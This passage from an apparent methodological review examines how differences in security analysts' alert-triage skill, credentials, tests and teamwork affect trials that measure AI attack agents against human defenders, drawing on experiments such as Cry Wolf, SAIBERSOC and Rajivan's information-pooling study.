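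The experiment also measured *precision*, the share of escalated alerts that were real. It averaged 80% in the first group and 42% in the second, which saw many more false alerts. The averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of the false alerts it saw, and the second about 23%. If people kept the first group's hit and false-alarm rates, the change in the mix of real and false alerts alone would cut their precision from about 74% to 31%. Organisers therefore can't use precision to compare the judgement of two defenders who worked on ranges with different amounts of harmless activity.

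This experiment reports each person's hit rate but doesn't show how much of the spread comes from their thresholds. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of software that ranks alerts, gives a more direct sign that thresholds differ. Four working SOC analysts marked alerts as "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info". On one unranked queue, three of them escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of the same alerts.

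The analysts must also have picked largely different alerts, so thresholds cannot fully explain their disagreement. The study calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. On this queue, kappa was close to 0. If the analysts had agreed about which alerts looked worst and only stopped at different points, nearly all of the strictest analyst's choices would have been among the others' choices. Kappa would then have been well above 0, and about 0.8 for the two stricter analysts.

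These figures need caution because the four analysts made 13,798 decisions in two sessions of about 45 minutes, each averaging one decision every 1.6 seconds. That is too fast to investigate each alert, so they presumably handled similar alerts in batches, and one difference of opinion about a common type of alert could change an escalation rate by many percentage points. Two of the analysts agreed much more (kappa 0.59) on a queue that software had ranked, and every alert they escalated was real. Agreement can be higher still with more care. The security engineers who labelled cases for *SIR-Bench* agreed on 94% of triage decisions (kappa 0.87), although the second engineer was reviewing the first one's label.

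In the experiment in *‘Give Me Structure’*, ten junior professional analysts each judged 80 alerts, including 20 for which a more senior analyst had supplied the answer. Five had learned the four-stage process and five worked in their usual way. Among those who worked in their usual way, the share of attack alerts that each analyst recognised ranged from 37.5% to 89%. They differed much less on harmless alerts, judging 91% to 100% correctly.

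This looks like a difference in sensitivity. Two of the analysts each escalated one harmless alert, but one caught 3 of 8 attack alerts and the other caught 8 of 9, which gives d′ values of about 1.1 and 2.6. A wrong rule of thumb can cause such a difference. One analyst dismissed an alert about a known backdoor program because the connection had only 10 packets of data, fewer than the 50 that the SOC considered relevant for password-guessing attacks. That number had nothing to do with backdoors.

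With 8 to 11 attack alerts per person, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points in the five hit rates, compared with the 21 observed. Kersten and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the ten analysts, but a test this small would miss even a fairly large one.

The five who had learned the process recognised between 82% and 100% of attack alerts, a narrower spread and a higher average than among the five who had not. If this result holds up, much of the spread among the untrained analysts came from habits that a SOC can change within weeks. However, the groups were not randomised. The first five recruits got the training and the next five did not, so the trained group may have been better to begin with.

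In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested twelve full-time analysts, from junior to senior, at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own SOC's records, using their usual tools. Four analysts got all six right, five got five, two got four and one got three. Overall, 83% of the decisions were correct.

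The twofold gap between the best and worst scores is weak evidence that the analysts differed in skill. If all twelve had been equally able and only the cases had differed in difficulty, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.88 cases, close to the observed 0.91. Six cases are far too few to rank analysts, and screening a trial's defenders with a quiz of this length would reveal almost nothing about their skill. The answer key is also debatable, because the paper lists one case as a false alarm but calls it a true alarm in a footnote.

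Each analyst gave between one and four correct written explanations, and those with higher scores did not always explain more cases correctly. One analyst classified all six cases correctly but could explain only one, while another classified five correctly and explained four. Moosmann and colleagues noticed that three of the strongest participants compared several log fields and checked them against the database of the company's machines. One of the weakest finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without looking at details such as addresses or domains. Analysts who rely on what feels normal may do well on familiar alerts and badly against an attack agent that does something new, but the experiment did not test this.

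### Differences between people and differences between alerts

A low score can mean a weak analyst or a hard set of alerts. Cry Wolf helps separate these explanations because everyone in a group judged the same 50 alerts. One can therefore compare people by the share of alerts they got right, and alerts by the share of people who got them right.

| Standard deviation of the share correct | 25 of 50 alerts real | 7 of 50 alerts real |
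|---|---|---|
| Between people | 12 points | 16 points |
| Between alerts | 22 points | 20 points |

The alerts differed more in difficulty than the participants did in skill. Everyone judged the easiest alerts correctly, but only 16% were right about the hardest one. After adjusting for chance, the variance between alerts was about four times the variance between people in the first group and one and a half times in the second. So if two defenders face different attacks in a trial, the difference between their scores may well be due more to the attacks than to their skill.

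The hard alerts were hard for different reasons. Some showed journeys within Europe that were only just possible, and participants probably escalated them to be safe. Others, of the Miami type, depended on one line in the playbook. Roden and Layman also compared the top 27% of participants by total score with the bottom 27%. The high scorers did at least as well on most alerts, but the low scorers did better on at least one, by about two people out of seven. With groups this small, that difference may be chance. If real, it would be an interaction like the one between attackers and defenders, in which the analyst who is better overall does worse against a particular attack.

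Other studies also find large differences between alerts. In the Eindhoven experiment, the odds of a correct decision were 85% lower for malware alerts than for alerts about network scans. In *Human Factors in Webserver Log File Analysis*, 65 IT professionals and novices examined excerpts from six server logs, and both their accuracy and the time they took depended on the type of attack. All twelve analysts in the German-speaking SOC recognised a routine vulnerability scan, but only nine recognised a blocked connection to a criminal's control server.

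Analysts with identical scores can make different mistakes. Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2024), in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, had four analysts judge the same ten alerts, at a median of ten minutes each. According to Moosmann and colleagues, each analyst got nine right. Three of the four errors were on alerts that deserved escalation and one was on an alert that did not, so the analysts did not all misjudge the same alert.

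*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) tested whole attacks instead of single alerts, and its results give reason for caution about the arithmetic of the wary and sceptical analysts. In the study, 124 master's students, working in 63 small groups, used a real university SOC's software for 50 minutes. The researchers inserted two attacks into recorded traffic. One imitated Mirai, a program that takes over devices by guessing their passwords, and raised several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a weakness in the mail server software Exim and raised exactly one.

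Twenty-two groups reported Mirai and 26 reported Exim. If each alert were an independent chance to notice the attack, many more groups should have caught Mirai than Exim. Alerts from one attack are not independent, since an analyst who misunderstands the first is likely to misunderstand the rest, and a burst of alerts may be harder to interpret than a single clear one. The scoring may also have affected these counts, because a report counted only if it gave the exact addresses of both the attacker and the victim. The 98% and 64% in the worked example are therefore best read as upper limits for analysts with those hit rates.

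The groups varied a good deal. Of the 63 groups, 23 found neither attack, 32 found one and 8 found both. But part of this variation came from the software. About half the groups worked with the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers had switched off 14% of the rules, those that mainly flagged policy violations such as the use of chat programs. Neither attack triggered any of the removed rules. Of the groups with fewer rules, 71% found at least one attack, compared with 57% of the others, and 7 groups found both, compared with 1. Chance could explain the first difference but probably not the second, so the same defenders would look less skilled on a range that produced more irrelevant alerts.

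### Students and professionals

Much of this evidence comes from students, whereas people running a trial of attack agents would normally want experienced defenders. But the junior analysts in the Eindhoven experiment were themselves interns from a university security programme, who did real first-line work for four to six months before others replaced them. Students can fairly represent the analysts in a SOC staffed this way, but they are less representative of a team with years of practice.

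Professionals are probably better than novices at telling malicious events from harmless ones. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, compared people with and without security knowledge on a simplified intrusion detection system. Those who knew more detected more malicious events and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. A lower threshold would have raised both rates, so the knowledge must have improved sensitivity (d′).

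Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that knowledge of the particular network mattered even more than general expertise, according to the summary of their work in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. An analyst who has watched a company's network for three years knows which server runs the nightly backup and which administrator works late, but she has no such knowledge of a cyber range she first saw that morning. Professionals in a trial may therefore lose much of their advantage over students unless the organisers give them time to learn the network.

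Professionals could differ from one another more or less than students do. The Cry Wolf participants received course credit or entry in a prize draw however well they did, so some may not have tried hard. SOCs also turn away the weakest applicants. Both are reasons to expect a narrower spread among professionals than the 17 or 18 points in that experiment. But Cry Wolf gave all participants the same few fields and explained how to interpret them, and participants spent about 15 to 20 seconds on each alert. In a real investigation, one analyst has far more opportunity to find a decisive log entry that another misses, which could widen the spread.

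Findings about students' thresholds for reporting an attack apply least well to professionals, because thresholds depend so much on the situation. The *SAIBERSOC* students knew that there would be at least one attack, earned a bonus for finding one and faced no penalty for a wrong report. Of their 162 reports, 48 described a real attack. Professionals in a trial also know that an attack is coming, so they may also lower their thresholds and catch attacks that they would have dismissed during normal work.

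## What experience, certificates and tests predict about a defender's performance

The easiest way to describe the defenders in a trial is by their credentials, such as years of experience, job titles and certificates. If credentials predicted performance well, organisers could use CVs to recruit evenly matched defenders, but few researchers have checked whether credentials do. Dawson and Thomson (2018), in *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce*, noted that there was little quantitative evidence on the aptitudes that security work requires, and Dalal, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational science and cybersecurity*, wrote that their field had barely begun to study the subject.

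### How researchers validate a predictor

Researchers validate a predictor by testing a group of people (or recording their experience or certificates) and correlating the results with a measure of how well the same people perform. This measure, called the *criterion*, is usually a supervisor's rating, a course grade or a score in an exercise. Psychologists call the correlation, r, the test's *validity*. It is 0 when the test scores and the criterion have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfect line.

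Squaring r gives the share of the variance in performance that the test explains. If test scores and performance are both measured in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction of someone's performance is r times their test score. With r = 0.3, someone 2 standard deviations above average on the test is predicted to perform 0.6 standard deviations above average. The variance of these predictions is r². The prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the two variances add up to the total variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 1 − r².

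With r = 0.3, the test explains 0.3² = 9% of the variance in performance and leaves 91% unexplained. The standard deviation among people with the same test score is therefore √0.91 ≈ 95% of the standard deviation among people in general. In the invented trial with three teams, the times to contain an attack had a standard deviation of 24.5 minutes. Among teams with the same score on this test, it would be 23.4 minutes.

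| r | Variance explained | Standard deviation left | Chance that the higher scorer of two people performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 95% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 87% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 71% | 75% |

The last column assumes that both scores follow a bell curve. A 60% chance of picking the better person is useful to an army that makes thousands of such choices, because the small advantage adds up. It is much less useful to someone who has three defending teams and needs to know how good they are.

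### Experience, job titles and certificates

One of the few direct tests of experience comes from Tracer FIRE, a training competition run by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Teams investigate a fictional attack by solving puzzles, such as finding a suspicious entry in a server's logs, and earn points for correct answers. For *Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (2015), McClain, Silva and colleagues asked 26 participants to rate how long they had worked with each of six topics and eight software tools. The correlation with the points each person earned was −0.007 for the sum of the 14 ratings, but 0.50 for the person's highest rating.

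The 0.50 correlation may largely reflect who typed in the team's answers. Only 12 of the 26 participants submitted any answers, and the game credited whoever submitted an answer, even if the whole team had worked it out. People with a high rating in at least one area were more likely to submit something (r = 0.54). Deep experience in one area may also help more than a little experience in many.

The zero correlation came from 26 people, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. Most participants had only a few months' experience in most of the areas, and the top rating was "more than three years", so the results cannot show whether someone with 15 years' experience is better than someone with four.

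McClain and colleagues also searched the 14 ratings for the combination that best predicted points, and found three that together explained 73% of the variance. In this formula, more experience of taking apart compiled programs predicts a lower score. With 14 candidate predictors and only 26 people, a formula can easily fit well by chance, so this one would need testing on new participants before anybody relied on it.

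In an earlier study of the same competition, *Factors Impacting Performance in Competitive Cyber Exercises*, Silva, McClain and colleagues (2014) recorded the computer activity of 11 security professionals. Those who spent longer on each answer were right more often (r = 0.64), and those who made more use of general-purpose software such as spreadsheets gave more correct answers (r = 0.81). Those who switched between tools more often gave more wrong answers (r = 0.88). These correlations are large but come from only 11 people, and organisers can observe such habits only once an exercise has begun. Switching tools may also be a result of being stuck rather than a cause of wrong answers.

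Defenders' ratings of their own skill don't seem to predict performance much better than their years of experience do. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes an exercise at Masaryk University. Five professional response teams of four people each defended a railway administration's network, and the attackers followed a fixed plan to put equal pressure on every team. Afterwards, the participants rated from 1 to 5 whether their knowledge and skills had been sufficient.

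| Team | Self-rated skill | Points lost to attacks | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | 10,750 | 72,955 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 8,500 | 91,243 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5,000 | 90,430 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 11,000 | 66,168 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 12,000 | 65,031 |

The most confident team lost more than twice as many points to the attackers as Team 5, which rated itself below average. Across the five teams, self-rated skill correlated at 0.27 with the final score and at 0.08 with success against the attacks. Five teams are far too few to estimate a correlation, but these teams had watched their own scores during the exercise, an advantage that defenders filling in a form before a trial would not have.

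Job titles are an even vaguer guide to skill, because organisations use the same title for different work. McClain and colleagues describe three kinds of security analyst. Many mainly check that software and virus protection are up to date, and rarely have the expertise to handle a serious incident. Others triage alerts and pass on anything complicated, and a third group investigates intrusions in depth. A trial could recruit eight "security analysts" with ten years' experience each, half of whom had never investigated an intrusion.

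The best evidence on certificates comes from *From C++ to Conscientiousness* (Dreibelbis, 2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of South Florida. It tested 139 security workers in two industries and asked their supervisors to rate their performance. Computer and security certificates were not related to the ratings or to the study's other predictors, which included problem-solving skill and technical knowledge. Everyone in the study already had a security job, so certificates might well still distinguish security workers from the general public, but trial organisers also choose among people who already work in security.

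### Reasoning, personality and technical knowledge

Dreibelbis had more success with psychological measures. Lif, Sommestad and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, list the five of her 12 measures that had a statistically significant correlation with the supervisors' ratings:

| Measure | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Learning orientation (motivation to learn new skills) | 0.32 | 10% |
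| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | 9% |
| Problem-solving | 0.29 | 8% |
| Error detection | 0.23 | 5% |
| Emotional stability | 0.17 | 3% |

The percentages overlap, so they cannot be added together. Dreibelbis concluded that reasoning, personality and motivation affect performance mainly by making people better at solving problems.

Technical knowledge did not correlate significantly with the ratings, which is surprising for such a technical job. With 139 people, any correlation below about 0.17 is not significant, so the true correlation for technical knowledge could be zero or as high as 0.3. The true correlation for conscientiousness could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.44. The ranges overlap, so the study doesn't establish that conscientiousness matters more than knowledge. However, knowledge is unlikely to explain much more than a tenth of the variance in these ratings.

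The ratings may also be a poor measure of skill. A supervisor can see which analysts finish their reports and ask good questions, but usually doesn't know which attacks an analyst missed, because nobody else noticed them either. Conscientious analysts may therefore get better ratings without catching more intruders.

Two armed forces have tested predictors against course grades instead. Lif and colleagues evaluated a Swedish test for choosing conscripts to train as "cyber soldiers", whose work includes detecting intrusions and finding weaknesses in systems. The three-hour paper test has 36 questions on knowledge of computers in general, security, networks, operating systems, programming and web technology. Another 38 questions test ability in reasoning, mathematics, spotting errors (for example, in code) and analytical thinking.

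In 2020, about 100,000 young Swedes filled in a web form and about 15,000 went on to general enlistment tests. Sixty-two of them took a cyber test, the armed forces chose 30 for training, and 27 finished. Among those 27, the cyber test had a correlation of 0.52 with average course scores, compared with 0.22 for the general intelligence test that every potential conscript takes. The ability half of the cyber test predicted scores much better (r = 0.61) than the knowledge half (r = 0.12).

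With 27 people, the true correlation behind the 0.52 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. The conscripts also did some of their coursework in groups, which made their individual scores less precise. When they retook the test 15 months later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, whereas intelligence tests repeated after a year at this age normally correlate at about 0.85. Lif and colleagues suspect that guessing and poor sleep affected the scores, although they note that small samples also tend to give lower correlations.

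Scores on the error-spotting questions had almost no relationship to scores on the rest of the ability half of the test. Yet experts had told the test's designers that this skill matters for reading logs, and error detection did predict ratings in Dreibelbis's study. Lif and colleagues could not tell whether the skill matters less than the experts thought or the questions failed to measure it.

Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues evaluated the US Air Force's Cyber Test on a much larger sample in *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training* (2014). They compared the scores 1,127 trainees got at the start of eight Air Force and Navy courses with their final grades. The correlation averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0.15 among network intelligence analysts to 0.46 among computer systems operators.

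This test consists mostly of technical questions, so its success seems to contradict the Swedish and Florida results. The Swedish result may differ only because the sample was small, since a correlation of 0.12 among 27 people is compatible with a true value of 0.37. The difference from Dreibelbis's workers is probably real. Both military teams regard a knowledge test partly as a measure of interest, since an 18-year-old who already knows how network addresses work probably learned it for fun and will keep learning. Among people who have worked in security for years, the same knowledge no longer indicates unusual interest, which is a plausible explanation for the difference.

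The US military's standard test of verbal and mathematical ability still predicted grades slightly better than the Cyber Test did, with an average correlation of 0.41. Adding the Cyber Test raised the correlation to about 0.46, and the share of variance in grades explained from 17% to 21%. Trippe and colleagues point out that gains smaller than this are worthwhile in a large recruitment programme. From June 2014, the Air Force used the Cyber Test to give a second chance to applicants who had narrowly missed the usual cut-off for these jobs.

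Both militaries were predicting who would do well on a course, and a good student may not become a good defender. The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment, a 2015 framework that Lif and colleagues review, is based on the idea that different security jobs suit different people. It measures critical thinking, including reasoning and working memory, along with traits suited to the particular job. Jobs can be proactive or reactive, and can happen in real time or allow deliberation. Reactive work requires vigilance and the ability to notice anomalies, and real-time work requires quick perception. Somebody who watches alerts during a trial would need all of these. A patient investigator with an impressive CV who excels at taking malicious programs apart over several days might do badly at this. The framework is plausible, but its developers have published little evidence that its scores predict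 performance.

*Investigating Cyber Performance*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, offers some support for testing attention. Among incident responders, two measures, the ability to shift attention and to direct it to the right place, predicted 53–60% of the variance in performance scores. This equals a correlation of 0.73–0.77, far higher than any in the Swedish, Florida or Air Force studies. Results this strong usually shrink when researchers repeat the study with new people.

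### Why a good predictor can look poor

Supporters of a test that correlates only weakly with performance have two standard defences. One is *range restriction*, where the people in the study are too similar for the test to tell them apart. People who can't read a log file don't get jobs in a SOC, so a study of working analysts will understate how much that skill matters.

Trippe and colleagues found this effect in Navy data. Of 118 trainees in a redesigned course on network operations, 42 failed. Among the 76 who passed, the Cyber Test correlated 0.39 with grades. The correlation rose to 0.46 when the researchers included those who failed, using their marks up to when they left. But the correlation for the general aptitude test barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.40, so widening the group does not always raise the correlation.

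Researchers can estimate what the correlation would have been in a more varied group. If r is the observed correlation and k is how many times larger the standard deviation of test scores is in the whole population than in the study, the corrected correlation is

R = kr / √(1 + (k² − 1)r²).

The general intelligence scores of Sweden's potential conscripts varied 2.25 times as much as those of the 27 who finished the training. Putting k = 2.25 and r = 0.22 into the formula gives

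R = 0.495 / √(1 + 4.06 × 0.048) ≈ 0.45,

which raises the variance explained from 5% to 20%.

The result depends heavily on k, which researchers often have to guess. Nobody gave the cyber test to all 100,000 young Swedes, so Lif and colleagues tried three values:

| Assumed k | Corrected correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 0.52 | 27% |
| 1.17 (as between the 62 candidates and the 27 graduates) | 0.58 | 34% |
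| 2.25 (as for the general intelligence test) | 0.81 | 66% |

All three rows describe the same 27 people. With the largest correction, the ability half and the general intelligence test together have a correlation of 0.94 with course scores. That is hard to believe, because it would leave only 12% of the variance for effort, illness, teaching and luck. The formula also assumes that the armed forces selected people on a single score, but they considered fitness, interests and psychological interviews too.

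A more elaborate correction raised the average correlation for the US Air Force's Cyber Test from 0.37 to 0.64, and for the general aptitude test from 0.41 to 0.73. But the gain from adding the Cyber Test to the aptitude test fell from 0.051 to 0.022.

An army choosing recruits from the whole population needs the corrected figure. Trial organisers choose among people who have already been selected, trained and employed, so they need the uncorrected figure for people like that. For example, if a test had a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants for security jobs, and hiring halved the spread of scores, the correlation among the people hired would be only about 0.28. The same test would then explain only 8% of the variance in performance among the defenders in the trial. A test or a record of experience would explain more in a trial that mixed students with veterans, because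 scores and experience would vary more.

The other defence is that the performance measure was poor. If luck causes part of the variation in performance scores, no test can predict that part. A test's correlation with the scores equals its correlation with skill multiplied by the square root of the share of score variance that is not due to luck. In the Cry Wolf experiment on alert triage, luck accounted for about half of the variance in hit rates in the group that saw only seven real alerts. A test that correlated 0.42 with skill would therefore have correlated about 0.30 with those hit rates (0.42 × √0.5).

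This defence is more helpful to trial organisers, who want to know a defender's lasting skill, not their luck on one day. It probably applies to the Tracer FIRE results, because McClain and colleagues call the points a crude measure. But a poor criterion can also make a test look better than it is. People who are good at exams do well on both course exams and aptitude tests, and Lif and colleagues acknowledge that their course grades depended heavily on general intelligence. They suggest that the knowledge half of their test might do better at predicting supervisors' ratings or results in exercises.

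Combining several sources of evidence would give a better measure of performance. *Predicting proficiency in cyber defense team exercises* (Henshel, Deckard and colleagues, 2016) used surveys of participants and observers together with intrusion detection logs from the Cyber Shield 2015 exercise. The logs record attacks that a team overlooked, which supervisors and participants can't report.

A *work sample* avoids some of these difficulties by testing people on a piece of the job itself. In a review that Lif and colleagues cite, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the correlation between work samples and job performance at 0.54 across occupations, slightly higher than the 0.51 for both tests of general reasoning and structured interviews. For a defender, a work sample could be a queue of alerts with known answers, but it would have to be much longer than the six cases given to the analysts in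 the German-speaking SOC.

### "Experienced, certified defenders" in a trial report

When a trial report uses this phrase, readers can at least infer that the defenders were probably not beginners. This matters because novices did worse in Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's experiment. Testing against more experienced defenders also makes the result more relevant to organisations that employ such people.

Describing defenders as "experienced" is a poor guide to how good they were compared with other professionals. Even if experience had a correlation of 0.3 with performance among people who already work in security, which is a generous assumption, defenders with experience one standard deviation above average would perform only 0.3 standard deviations above average, on average, and about 38% of them would be worse than the average professional.

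Matching descriptions of the defenders' experience and certificates are an equally poor reason to treat two trials as comparable. Suppose two organisations each test the same attack agent against three teams, and the descriptions of the teams are identical. If the teams varied as much as in the invented trial, and the descriptions again had a correlation of 0.3 with performance, the average times to contain the attack would typically differ by about 15 minutes between the trials, which is more than the 10-minute difference between the two agents in the invented trial.

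With little extra work, organisers could give readers more useful facts, such as what the defenders do in their normal jobs, whether they had used the trial's security software before, and how long they had to learn the network (three hours in Brno). The most useful addition would be each defender's results on the same work-sample test, which organisers could also use to adjust the trial's results.

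## How teamwork turns individual skill into detection and response

A work-sample test can measure each defender's skill, but not how well the defenders work together. An intrusion leaves traces on several machines, different people see those traces, and the person who recognises the attack often has to persuade someone else to stop it. Two teams with equally skilled members can therefore get very different results against the same attack agent.

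### Team cognition

*Team cognition* is the thinking a team does as a unit, such as working out what is happening or deciding what to do. Suppose two analysts are on duty during the invented intrusion. One has an alert that a program may have read passwords from an employee's laptop. The other, who watches the servers, has just seen an administrator log in to a file server from the same laptop. Either event alone might be innocent, since security software raises false alarms and administrators borrow laptops, but together they almost certainly mean that somebody has stolen a password.

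To make the connection, the analysts need a similar picture of the situation, so that both are looking for an intruder who moves between machines. The first analyst has to know that her colleague watches the servers. One of them also has to mention the right event before the agent reaches the domain controller.

*Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (Rajivan, 2014), a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, reviews the main theories of teamwork. According to the most widely used, the theory of *shared mental models*, teams do well when their members understand the task and the situation in similar ways. Its supporters point to expert teams that coordinate almost without speaking. Another theory concerns *transactive memory*, the knowledge of who knows what, which lets people go to the colleague who has the information they need. Analysts at the government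 SOC in CISA's advisory lacked this knowledge and closed a genuine alert because they couldn't work out who owned the server.

Both theories treat team cognition as something in the members' heads. Nancy Cooke, the psychologist who supervised Rajivan's dissertation, argues that it lies in their interaction. *Cyber situation awareness and teamwork* (Cooke, Champion and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of one analyst who knows about an attempt to overload a server and another who has seen two similar attacks on a different network. Neither is aware of the larger attack until they talk, so adding up what each knew beforehand would not reveal that awareness.

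The disagreement matters most for measurement. A researcher who believes in shared mental models can give each defender a questionnaire and check whether the answers match. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, an article on Cooke's theory, concludes that researchers have to measure the team as a whole, in the setting where it works, which in practice means recording what people tell one another. Cooke's view seems the better fit for a SOC, because specialists should not all know the same things. Individual knowledge can still matter under this theory, and more talk isn't necessarily better, since a team may be silent either because its members know one another's jobs well or because nobody is sharing information.

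### Redundant and chained roles

How much individual skill matters also depends on how a team divides its work. If n people each have an independent chance p of catching an attack, and only one needs to catch it, the team's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to one analyst judging n alerts. If n steps must all succeed, each with an independent chance p, the team's chance is pⁿ.

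| Structure | Chance for each person or step | Chance for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five watchers can catch the attack | 20% | 67% |
| | 40% | 92% |
| | 60% | 99% |
| | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Detection, escalation and containment must all succeed | 50% | 13% |
| | 80% | 51% |
| | 95% | 86% |

When a team needs only one watcher to spot an attack, a 20-point gap in detection rates between weak watchers becomes a 25-point gap between their teams. Between strong watchers (60% and 80%), the same gap shrinks to about one point. When everyone in a chain must succeed, a 15-point gap between good performers grows to 35 points.

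The slope of each formula is the factor by which teamwork multiplies a small difference in individual skill. For n watchers, the factor is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which for five watchers is about 2 when p is 20% and less than 0.01 when p is 80%. For a chain of n steps, it is npⁿ⁻¹, which for three steps is 1.9 when p is 80% and 2.7 when p is 95%. Excellent and merely good teams may therefore look identical in a trial that only records whether they noticed the attack, but very different in one that records whether they contained it.

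The distribution of skill within a team matters too. When only one watcher needs to notice an attack, an expert can make up for several novices. Four watchers with a 20% chance of noticing and one with an 80% chance will together catch 92% of attacks, as many as five watchers with a 40% chance each. In a chain of steps that must all succeed, though, one novice can undo the work of several experts. A team whose three steps have success rates of 95%, 95% and 50% succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 51% if every step had the average rate of 80%.

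Adding watchers also adds false alarms. If each of the five escalates 2% of harmless events, independently of the others, the team escalates almost 10%. If each escalates 20%, the team escalates 67%. Somebody has to review every escalated event.

That person is usually the next one in a chain, so real organisations combine both structures. Rajivan describes triage analysts whose reports go to colleagues for review and then to a senior analyst, who decides whether several reports belong to the same attack. Dalal and colleagues explain that in some organisations the SOC only detects incidents and forwards them to a separate response team. In many others, one group does both jobs.

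### Why teammates are not independent

An attack that fools one analyst will probably fool others, whereas the 92% for five watchers assumes that their misses are independent. Suppose that half of all attacks are obvious, and each watcher has a 75% chance of catching one, while the other half are subtle, and each watcher has a 5% chance. Each watcher still catches 40% of attacks on average, but the five together catch nearly all the obvious attacks and only 23% of the subtle ones, or 61% overall. Five independent watchers with only a 20% chance each would catch 67%.

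In a chain, the same kind of dependence helps. If each step always succeeds against half of attacks and has a 60% chance against the other half, the average is 80% per step, as before. But the team now stops 61% of attacks instead of 51%, because its steps tend to fail on the same attacks. The steps can also affect one another directly. A senior analyst is more likely to make the right decision after a clear report from triage than after a vague one, which may lead them to close a genuine incident.

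Some teams have less redundancy than their size suggests. In *Network Defense and Team Cognition* (Bradbury, 2016), seven teams of three graduate students defended a mock company. One member of each team was responsible for the web server, another for the administrative machines and the third for the sales machines. If each member keeps to their own area, only one person is watching for an attack on the sales machines.

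Other obstacles come from the organisation. Cooke and colleagues interviewed ten security experts and observed two exercises, one for US Air Force Academy cadets and the other an international competition with 86 teams. In several cases, teammates wasted time duplicating each other's work because they hadn't said what they were working on. Analysts preferred to claim important discoveries for themselves, and some employers encouraged this by rewarding individual finds. A government analyst said that alerts became classified once they looked suspicious enough, sometimes above the clearance of the person who had reported them, which made it harder for analysts to recognise similar alerts. These accounts are believable, but they don't show how many attacks defenders missed as a result.

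Champion, Rajivan and colleagues drew on the same fieldwork in *Team-based cyber defense analysis* (2012) and identified team structure, communication and information overload as the main problems. They then ran a pilot experiment in which, according to Bradbury, three-person teams classified 30 alerts in 30 minutes and then 144 alerts in an hour. Accuracy fell by 16% in the second session, partly because of more false alarms and a lack of communication. But the teams also had less than half as much time for each alert and had already worked through one session, so haste or tiredness could have reduced both accuracy and communication.

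### Clues that only one analyst holds

Rajivan ran the best experiment on what analysts tell one another. He recruited 30 teams of three through advertisements and mailing lists at his university, paid each person $10 an hour and gave them brief training. Each member then got eight descriptions of attacks on a fictional network. Four were shared with at least one teammate, two were unique to that person, and two were isolated events of no importance.

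The unique clues were the difficult part because they belonged to two large attacks that nobody could recognise alone. Each member held one of the three clues to each attack. The members studied their descriptions for 10 minutes, discussed them for 25 and then reported the large attacks they had found. Experimenters counted how often anyone mentioned each clue.

In the first round, 63% of the mentions concerned shared clues and only 16% concerned unique ones. *Information pooling bias in collaborative security incident correlation* (2018), Rajivan and Cooke's journal article on the experiment, states that teams were three times more likely to discuss incidents that most members already knew about. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable because each shared clue was on two or three people's lists, so shared clues made up 12 of the 24 descriptions handed out and unique clues only 6. If all the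 members had read their lists aloud, they would have mentioned shared clues twice as often as unique ones. They mentioned them nearly four times as often, so teams do seem to have favored shared clues by more than the distribution explains.

Teams that spent more of their discussion on unique clues found more attacks (r = 0.38), and teams that spent more on shared clues found fewer (r = −0.42). With 30 teams, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.65. Causation might also run in the other direction, if better teams dealt with the shared clues quickly and had time left for the unique ones.

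The second round is stronger evidence because Rajivan randomly assigned the teams to three kinds of software. Ten teams kept using the presentation slides from the first round, ten used a wiki, and ten used a prototype display that showed possible links between members' clues and let them hide clues they had finished discussing.

| Software | Mentions that concerned unique clues | Unique clues identified, out of 6 | Standard deviation between teams |
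|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 19% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Wiki | 17% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Prototype display | 30% | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The prototype's advantage over slides was about one standard deviation, a large effect. Teams in all three conditions did about equally well on the shared clues. The wiki didn't help, so giving analysts an ordinary place to share documents is apparently not enough to make them share the right facts. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better discussion, because the prototype also pointed out some of the links the teams were supposed to discover.

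Even with the prototype, the average team missed more than a third of the unique clues. An attack agent that triggers the same warning on everyone's screen would have little chance against such a team, but it might escape by leaving a single trace with each analyst, even if every analyst judged their own trace sensibly.

### Whether quieter and more specialised teams do better

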